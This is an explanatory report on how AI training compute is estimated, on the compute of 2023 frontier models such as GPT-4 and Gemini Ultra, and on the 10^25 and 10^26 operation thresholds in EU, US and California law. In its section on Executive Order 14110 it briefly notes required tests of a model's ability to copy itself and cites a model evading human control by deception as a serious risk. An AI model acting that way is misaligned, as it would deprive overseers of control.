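# Frontier AI models in 2023: GPT-4, Gemini and the 10^25 FLOP threshold

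## How training compute is measured and estimated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In 2023 the largest training runs reached roughly 10^25 operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were the best-known models trained at about that scale. Neither company published its figure, so outsiders had to estimate it. That same year, a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and EU negotiators chose 10^25 as the threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders can only estimate whether its model exceeds a threshold, and the error in the estimate is sometimes larger than the tenfold gap between the two thresholds.

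### Totals and speeds

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse because many authors write "FLOPs" for the total and chip makers write "FLOPS" for the speed.

NVIDIA gives the peak speed of its H100, a common training chip, as 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of that peak would take about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

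Counting conventions differ slightly. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step, which some authors count as one operation and others as two. Older papers use the petaFLOP-day, which is a day of computation at 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 10^20 FLOP. Totals usually cover only the final version of a model, excluding the developer's failed runs and small experiments.

### Why compute became a proxy for capability

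*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), training data and compute increase. A developer can therefore train small models and extend the curve to estimate how well a much larger one will predict text.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama team used small models, trained with at most 10^22 FLOP each, and the older Llama 2 models to forecast how its largest model would score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The largest model took almost four thousand times as much compute as the biggest small one, but the forecast was only slightly too low. In 2024 Epoch AI, the research group behind most public compute estimates, attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale and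 called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities.

The other third adds up over time. Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have dominated recent gains. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Compute is therefore a fair guide to the relative strength of models of similar design from the same period, but a much poorer one across several years.

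### Epoch AI and its database

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of estimating compute, both of which go back to a 2018 analysis by OpenAI. That analysis had only about 15 data points. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI development, raised the number to more than 120 in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*. By mid-2025 its database had over 3,700 models, many without a compute figure.

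To find large models, Epoch's staff check benchmark leaderboards, the model repository Hugging Face and company announcements, and run web searches in English and 15 other languages. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might exceed that level but whose developers had disclosed too little to confirm it. It cites the US order and the EU act among the reasons for keeping the list. In an opinion piece for a computing journal, summarised in Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch has also asked developers to publish their compute figures.

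### Estimating from the hardware

If an outsider knows which chips a developer used and for how long, the estimate is one multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They fall short because they wait for data from memory or from one another over the network, and because no developer can divide the work perfectly among thousands of them. Epoch AI puts the typical figure for large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent.

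Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI disclosed that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work for one V100 chip or one day for 2,500 of them. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch assumed a utilisation of 30 per cent:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

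Two of these inputs, the utilisation and the 16-bit format, are guesses. With a utilisation of 50 per cent, the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22. Epoch assumed the 16-bit format because a large company in 2020 would probably have used it. The format affects the result because chips work faster on shorter numbers. NVIDIA's peak figure for the H100, for example, is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones.

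Sometimes training compute can be estimated only from cost. Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, almost entirely on the company's comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The resulting range, 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, covers nearly the whole gap between the EU threshold of 10^25 and the US threshold of 10^26.

### Counting the operations

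The second method needs no knowledge of the chips. For a language model the rule of thumb is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. The model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust it (the backward pass). At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add 4 more. If a developer goes through the same data several times, its tokens are counted each time.

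Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try the rule out. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the same figure, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta's engineers may well have used the same formula. The hardware offers a more independent check. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours of training, and its chips ran at about 400 trillion FLOP per second each, 41 per cent of their peak, during the main stage. Multiplying these gives 4.4 × 10^25, about 17 per cent more. Some of the excess is probably work that the lower figure does not cover because it was outside the main pre-training run. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 30 to 50 per cent utilisation would have estimated 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25.

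The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. This omission comes to about 4 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, based on a derivation in *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model.

The error can be far larger for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters. Trinity Large, one of the models in *UberWeb* (2026), has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about thirty times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

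Where both methods are possible, Epoch prefers counting, since it does not depend on a guess about utilisation.

### Inferring compute from test scores

Many developers disclose neither the chips used to train a model nor its parameters and data. For some of these models, Epoch falls back on benchmark imputation, which estimates training compute from benchmark scores, since more compute tends to bring higher scores.

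1. Epoch collects scores on standard tests, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU and the science test GPQA, for models whose compute is known.
2. For each test it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve of score against compute that starts flat, climbs and flattens again near full marks.
3. It finds the undisclosed model's score on each curve and reads off the compute that goes with it.
4. It takes the median of these readings across all the tests.

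To check the procedure, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, one at a time, and estimated each from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2 was close, at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP against an actual 3.0 × 10^24. For DeepSeek-v2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 against an actual 1.0 × 10^24. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25. That error was smaller, less than a factor of two, but it would have mattered more to a regulator because it wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold.

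DeepSeek-v2 shows the main weakness of estimating compute from benchmark scores. A developer with better methods gets higher scores from the same compute, so the curve overestimates the compute used. Epoch tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It declined to impute a figure for Google's later Gemini 2.0 Pro because it judged that progress in algorithms would have pushed the estimate too high. It also leaves out "reasoning" models, which do extra computation while answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. The test could only use models with known compute, many of them with published weights, but the method is meant for closed models from other companies, where its error could well be larger than 2.2.

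### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives each database entry a confidence grade, which corresponds to an interval that Epoch expects to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The last column below applies the grades to a hypothetical model with an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Grade | True value lies within | Typical basis | Interval around 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | Reported details, or only utilisation guessed | 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 |
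| Likely | 10 times | A further detail missing, such as the number format | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | Plausible ranges for unreported chips and training time | 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 |

Epoch's own example of a Speculative entry is GPT-4.

The two legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. A Confident interval spans a factor of nine, so it fits between them only if the central estimate is between about 3.0 and 3.3 × 10^25. A Likely interval spans a factor of a hundred, so it cannot fit. Values near the centre of an interval are still more probable than values at its edges. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is a common assumption, the imaginary model with a Likely grade has about three chances in five of lying between the thresholds, one in five of lying below both, and one in five of lying above both. That may be good enough for a study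 of trends, where errors partly cancel out across hundreds of models, but it is weak evidence that a particular company has a legal duty.

Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year up to 2024. At that pace, a tenfold error in estimating a model's compute is equivalent to about a year and a half of growth at the frontier.

Even careful estimates can be off by a factor of several. Vladimir_Nesov, who posts detailed compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models began with a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026, he reworked the figures in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), assuming a quarter of that compute. To keep the rest of his estimate consistent, he changed his earlier assumptions about the number format, the active parameters and the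 amount of data per parameter, each of which had been reasonable enough.

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It believed another 22 were below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out.

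## GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and the other leading models of 2023

By Epoch's figures, only three of the leading models of 2023 clearly took more than 10^25 FLOP to train: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and Google's Gemini Ultra. The American start-up Inflection AI put its Inflection-2 at about 10^25 FLOP. Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2 took less. The table lists these models and three other large ones in order of release. The figures come from *Compute-intensive models*, a view of Epoch's database with entries up to March 2025.

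| Model | Developer and month | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Epoch's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March | 2.1 × 10^25 | Second-hand reports of chips and training time | Speculative |
| SenseChat | SenseTime, April | 3.9 × 10^24 | Size of the company's cluster, assumed training time | Speculative |
| PaLM 2 | Google, May | 7.3 × 10^24 | Leaked parameter and token counts | Likely |
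| Claude 2 | Anthropic, July | 3.9 × 10^24 | Separate calculation, inputs not in the entry | Speculative |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute, September | 3.8 × 10^24 | Developer's own figure | Confident |
| Titan | Amazon, September | 4.8 × 10^24 | Parameter and token counts, checked against chips | Likely |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI, November | 2.2 × 10^25 | Benchmark imputation | Unknown |
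| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI, November | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's own figure | Confident |
| Gemini Ultra | Google, December | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmarks and guesses about hardware | Speculative |

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, argued that the real reason was that rivals could replicate the design.

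Most of what outsiders believe about GPT-4's training comes from an article that the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published for paying subscribers on 10 July 2023. By the next day, someone had posted the details on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarises them: a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, 13 trillion training tokens and a training cost of around $63 million. According to the leaked text, OpenAI ran about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 per cent of their peak speed, for a total of about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Utilisation was reportedly low partly because the run kept failing and OpenAI had to restart it from saved copies.

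An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At one-third utilisation for 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, the arithmetic is:

25,000 × 312 trillion × 1/3 × 8.2 million = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches Epoch's figure. Epoch also worked from hardware and training time, and its entry for GPT-4 lists 25,000 A100s.

The figure of 25,000 GPUs predates both the leak and GPT-4's release. On 10 February, *Analysts positive on NVIDIA's ChatGPT, AI opportunity* (Boughedda, 2023) quoted a Morgan Stanley research note in which the bank's analysts said they thought "GPT 5" was then being trained on 25,000 GPUs. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, so the analysts either meant a later model or had the details wrong. Outsiders soon applied the number to GPT-4 anyway. One early calculation combined it with guesses of 90 days and 50 per cent utilisation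 and got about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The training time of 90 to 100 days seems to have been first reported in the July leak.

SemiAnalysis later cut its chip count by a fifth. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives about 20,000 A100s but keeps the total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and the 90 to 100 days of training, which would require utilisation of about 42 per cent. Since the total did not change with the chip count, it was probably not calculated from that count.

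The leaked figure of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP may have come from counting operations. According to the leak, GPT-4 has 16 experts (sub-networks) of about 111 billion parameters each, and each token passes through two of them. Those two alone would account for 6 × 222 billion parameters × 13 trillion tokens = 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Another 54 billion parameters that process every token would bring the total to 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and the model's size to 1.83 trillion parameters, close to the reported 1.8 trillion. This consistency is only weak evidence that the leaked figures are right, because someone could have calculated some of them from the others.

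Inflection AI, a competitor, wrote in March 2024 that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which took about 10^25 FLOP. If Inflection's figure and Epoch's assumption are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But Inflection may have based its figure on the same leak as other estimates.

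Epoch's 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It is much narrower than the estimate's "Speculative" grade would allow and ends well below 10^26, but it includes values below 10^25. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in ten chance that GPT-4 was under the EU's threshold. In its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25, Epoch described the same estimate as "low-precision", which sounds firmer than "Speculative", although neither the figure nor the method had changed.

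### PaLM 2, Claude 2 and other models below 10^25

Google announced PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023 without reporting its training compute. Six days later the broadcaster CNBC published figures from internal documents: 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb, which Google's own report on PaLM 2 also suggests, then gives:

6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion = 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP

PaLM 2 would have needed over a third more parameters or tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The Likely grade allows for an error of that size. Most of the doubt is about whether the leaked numbers are right and whether they describe the version Google released.

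There is less evidence about Claude 2, released in July. Anthropic disclosed that the model's training data ended in early 2023 and that roughly 10 per cent of it was not in English, but it disclosed nothing that leads directly to a compute figure. Epoch's estimate is 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure would have to be 2.6 times higher to reach 10^25, and an error of that size is well within the margin for an estimate Epoch labels Speculative. Claude 2 was probably below the threshold, but nobody outside Anthropic can be sure.

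Falcon-180B's training compute is hardly in doubt. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, reported 43,500 petaFLOP-days, or 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a calculation from the model's 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens gives the same figure. The compute for Amazon's Titan can also be calculated in two ways. Counting operations gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and 13,760 A100s running for 48 days at an assumed 30 per cent utilisation give 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

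Epoch estimated the training compute of SenseChat, from the Chinese company SenseTime, in two ways. It first assumed that SenseTime had used its entire cluster of 27,000 GPUs for 30 days at 30 per cent utilisation. It then assumed that the company had trained its 180-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio at the time. Both methods give 3.89 × 10^24 FLOP, but they rest on so many guesses that the match to three digits is luck.

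Epoch estimated that Grok-1, the first model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained with about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues counted 42 models from 2023 trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, twice as many as from 2022. Epoch's mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP includes only four from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra.

### GPT-4 Turbo and Inflection-2

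OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023 as a more capable and cheaper version of GPT-4, and again did not disclose its training compute. Epoch inferred 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size could put the true figure exactly at 10^25. Epoch rated its confidence "Unknown" and noted that the model might be smaller than GPT-4 or use fewer of its parameters for each token.

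Patel and Nishball also thought GPT-4 Turbo was smaller. In their account, OpenAI used much of its additional compute on small models that were cheap to run, and trained them for longer than is usual for their size. A small model with a long training run can take as much compute as a large one with a short run, so GPT-4 Turbo's size alone doesn't show whether it passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But their account does make the imputed figure harder to trust, since imputation tends to overestimate the compute of efficiently trained models.

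Inflection AI was more open, writing on 22 November that it had trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s for "~10²⁵ FLOPs", partly using 8-bit numbers. This is plausible, since Patel and Nishball put the best 8-bit utilisation in large runs at about 35 per cent, and at that rate 5,000 chips would need 33 days.

The developer's own figure of "~10²⁵" is too rounded to establish whether Inflection-2 was above the threshold, since true values of 9.7 × 10^24 and 1.03 × 10^25 would both round to it. The database gives 1.001 × 10^25, but according to a staff note, the last digit is there only because of a software quirk.

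### Gemini Ultra

Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023. It said it trained the model on its own TPU v4 chips, in pods of 4,096 spread over several data centres, but did not say how many pods it used or for how long. Epoch estimated the training compute at 5 × 10^25 FLOP by combining the model's benchmark scores with what it calls "guesstimates" about the hardware.

For the hardware, Epoch's published notebook cites two second-hand reports. SemiAnalysis thought that Google could have used 14 pods, or about 57,000 chips. The technology news site The Information reported that Google had gathered 77,000 for the Gemini effort. A TPU v4 has a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the training time makes a larger difference than the number of chips:

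| Chips | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57,000 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| 77,000 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

The dispute over Epoch's figure is about this training time. An outside forecaster noticed that the text of Epoch's notebook gave a range of three to six months, while the code used one to six, so one of them must be a mistake. The code's range produced a hardware estimate of 6 × 10^25, but changing it to three to six months raised the estimate to about 10^26, the level of the US threshold. The forecaster also thought that Epoch's assumed utilisation of 40 to 60 per cent was too high, which would lower the estimate, and settled on 8 × 10^25.

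Correcting the code would less than double Epoch's published figure, because the figure also depends on benchmark scores. If Epoch weighted the two parts equally on a logarithmic scale, the benchmark part must have been about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the corrected total would be about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Other estimates of Gemini Ultra's training compute are similar. In August 2023, before the model came out, Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's training compute fivefold by the end of the year, which would have meant about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. In a June 2024 article, they wrote only that Gemini Ultra's compute was of similar magnitude to GPT-4's or higher, and a chart in the article put it at about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

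If the chip counts are even roughly right, Gemini Ultra was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, since a single month of training would have been enough. The total was more likely than not below 10^26 FLOP, but a run of five or six months, which can't be ruled out, would have reached or exceeded that.

### When Epoch published its estimates

Epoch's estimates could have influenced the two laws only if they appeared early enough. President Biden signed the US order on 30 October 2023, and EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December.

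Epoch AI had some estimate for GPT-4 well before either date. Its dashboard of key figures, *Machine Learning Trends* (2023), went online on 11 April. In a comment under *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, a reader pointed out that the site put the cost of GPT-4's training run at $40 million, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that it was over $100 million. Epoch's best guess was that Altman's number included costs beyond the compute for the final run. Epoch presumably had a compute figure by then, since it is hard to price a training run without first estimating its size, but the comment is undated and does not give one.

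The next evidence of GPT-4's training compute is Epoch AI's announcement of an expanded database. Its new entries include GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but it does not mention Gemini, so it probably dates from between May and December 2023. Epoch wrote that training compute had grown by nearly eight orders of magnitude between AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and GPT-4. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so GPT-4 must have taken somewhat under 5 × 10^25. That is consistent with the current estimate but too imprecise to confirm it.

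The April 2024 report by Rahman and colleagues gives a tighter figure of roughly 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, since it put Falcon-180B's 3.8 × 10^24 at about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. By March 2025 the database listed the present estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 and its interval. It is unclear exactly when that estimate first appeared, but the date may not matter much for the question of influence, because the leak had put an almost identical total, 2.15 × 10^25, into circulation in July 2023. Anyone drafting a threshold that autumn could have taken GPT-4's approximate compute from the leak without looking at Epoch's work.

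Google announced Gemini Ultra five weeks after the US order and two days before the EU agreement, so Epoch's estimate for the model came too late to influence the first and almost certainly too late to influence the second. Epoch seems to have lowered the estimate since. In February 2024, the background notes to a forecasting question listed Epoch's figure as 9 × 10^25 FLOP, while the later database lists 5 × 10^25. The older figure is close to the notebook's result for a training time of three to six months, but that may be a coincidence.

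### What the compute bought

The best-known result in the GPT-4 technical report came from a simulated US bar exam. GPT-4 scored in around the top 10 per cent of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10 per cent. GPT-4 also scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and could take images as input. OpenAI said it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models with no more than a thousandth of its compute, but the report revealed little else about scale.

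Google claimed that Gemini Ultra had the best results so far on 30 of 32 benchmarks, and that it scored 90.0 per cent on MMLU, just above the 89.8 per cent attributed to human experts. Whether it beat GPT-4 on MMLU depends on how the test is run. Google sampled 32 chains of reasoning for each question and took the majority answer when enough of them agreed. GPT-4 scored 87.3 per cent with that method. With the usual method, in which the model sees five worked examples and answers once, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent. By Epoch's figures, Google used more than twice as much compute as OpenAI but gained little on this test, which Patel and Nishball blamed on an inferior architecture.

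GPT-4's lead lasted unusually long. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. In an analysis with data up to June 2026, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, and the median lead since GPT-4 was about seven weeks.

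Some of that contrast comes from how Epoch counts. Any increase in the score, even one within the margin of error, ends a lead, so several of the later leads would be somewhat longer under a stricter rule. Epoch also calculates the index in hindsight. It does not publish scores for models from before 2023, so an earlier model might have led for as long. Still, small corrections would not close the gap between 352 days and 98.

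Greater compute probably does not explain why Claude 3 Opus outperformed GPT-4. Epoch estimates from benchmark scores that Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than its estimate for GPT-4, but the two estimates are too rough to determine which model used more.

GPT-4's training run soon stopped being exceptional. Patel and Nishball calculated in 2024 that a cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat it in four days. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could do more than 20 such runs a month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

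## The US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the reporting threshold for developers at 10^26 training operations. Probably no model released by then had reached it. GPT-4, the largest model available at the time by Epoch's figures, had used about a fifth of that amount.

### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The companies covered included those that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to. They had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and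 how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour.

Until the federal standards agency NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing events through software, and on the model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, and it did not let the government stop a training run or a release.

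Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model contains no compute figure. It covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Helping non-experts to make biological weapons is one example, and evading human control by deception is another. A developer can hardly apply that definition to a model it has not trained yet, so the order also set numerical thresholds:

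| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | Peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with network links above 100 gigabits per second |

The order required the Commerce Secretary to define the "technical conditions" for reporting, in consultation with other departments, and to update them regularly. All three thresholds applied only until the Secretary defined those conditions.

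A separate provision told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The interim test for these reports combined two of the thresholds. The model had to need more than 10^26 operations and be trained on a cluster of the size in the table.

The Biden administration did not fully specify which operations count toward the threshold. Its definition of a floating-point operation includes any "assignment" involving floating-point numbers, so, read literally, even storing one counts. Section 4.2 also does not specify whether to include compute from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or from failed runs. These ambiguities could affect whether a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations must be reported, though not one trained with 2 ×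 10^25.

### How high the thresholds were

The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second was far above the capacity of any cluster known to have trained a model in 2023. GPT-4's reported 25,000 A100s had a combined peak of 7.8 × 10^18 operations per second, about 8 per cent of the threshold. The order did not specify a number format, which can determine whether a cluster of newer chips reaches the threshold. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, a size that several companies were planning by 2024, falls about 1 per cent short with 16-bit numbers and reaches nearly twice the threshold with 8-bit numbers.

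At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster exactly at the reporting threshold for clusters would need 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models. A cluster a quarter of that size could do the same work in under four months. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. A thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would pass it in three days. The order gives no reason for the difference, but biological models are usually much smaller than language models, and the danger the order associates with them is unusually specific. This threshold did cover a model released while the order was in force, the protein model ESM3, which the American start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024. The company put its training compute at about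 1.07 × 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold.

### Where the number came from

Section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing 10^26 and cites no estimate of any model's compute. The best clue to the aim is a set of voluntary commitments that the White House obtained on 21 July 2023 from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. The document named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of released models. So the White House had already decided, three months before the order, to concentrate on the next generation of models, although the commitments contained no compute figure.

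*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a level above which a regulator might treat a model as potentially dangerous. Its co-authors included people from AI companies, universities and think tanks. The order's drafters may plausibly have taken the number from this paper or from someone who had read it, though the resemblance alone does not prove it.

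The threshold of 10^26 operations is 4.8 times Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's uncertainty interval for GPT-4 puts the ratio between 2.3 and 12, so even the highest compute estimate in that interval is below the threshold. Frontier training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the gap was equivalent to about one year of growth.

Epoch's estimate may have influenced the US threshold, but the order does not document this, and the number would probably have been the same without it. Anyone looking for the smallest power of ten that exempted every released model would have chosen 10^26, whether they thought GPT-4 had taken 1.1 × 10^25 operations or 9 × 10^25. The July 2023 leak was precise enough to support that choice, and officials could also have asked OpenAI.

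If the drafters did choose it this way, the number was arbitrary in one sense, because nobody had shown that a dangerous ability appears at 10^26 operations. A model at 9 × 10^25 could be just as capable as one slightly above the threshold. The best defense of the number is that crossing it only led to a report, not a ban or a finding of danger, and few companies could afford to cross it. A developer could also work out in advance whether a model would cross the threshold, but not whether it would meet the order's own definition of a dual-use model. A misplaced threshold would have led to some unnecessary paperwork or some missed reports until the Commerce Department changed it. This defense is much weaker for a threshold that nobody updates.

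### The proposed rule, the revocation and Grok-3

In January 2024 the White House announced that it was using the Defense Production Act to require the reports. That September the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report quarterly if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The department could have replaced the interim number for models, but it proposed keeping it. The bureau also proposed keeping the figure of 10^20 for clusters, but raising the network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

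The bureau had not finalised the rule when Biden left office. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms. Some papers wrongly name Executive Order 14179 as the rescinding order. Trump signed that order three days later, and it required agencies to review what they had done under the Biden order.

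Four weeks after the revocation, xAI released Grok-3. Its training compute is estimated at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which would exceed the threshold even if the estimate were four times too high. That is about 22 times the compute of GPT-4, released 23 months earlier, and implies nearly fivefold growth a year. On that trend, some model could have crossed 10^26 by the spring of 2024, but Grok-3 seems to have been the first released model to clearly do so.

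Elon Musk wrote in early January 2025 that Grok-3's main training run was complete. The order was still in force then, and its reporting duty covered planned and ongoing training, so xAI should have reported the model well before its release. Section 4.2 did not require the government to publish such reports, so xAI or the Commerce Department would have to confirm whether the company filed one.

### The state laws

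California's legislature had already used 10^26 in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in the Biden order. Unlike the order, the law specifies that the total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which the model's attempts earn rewards) and other material changes to an earlier model.

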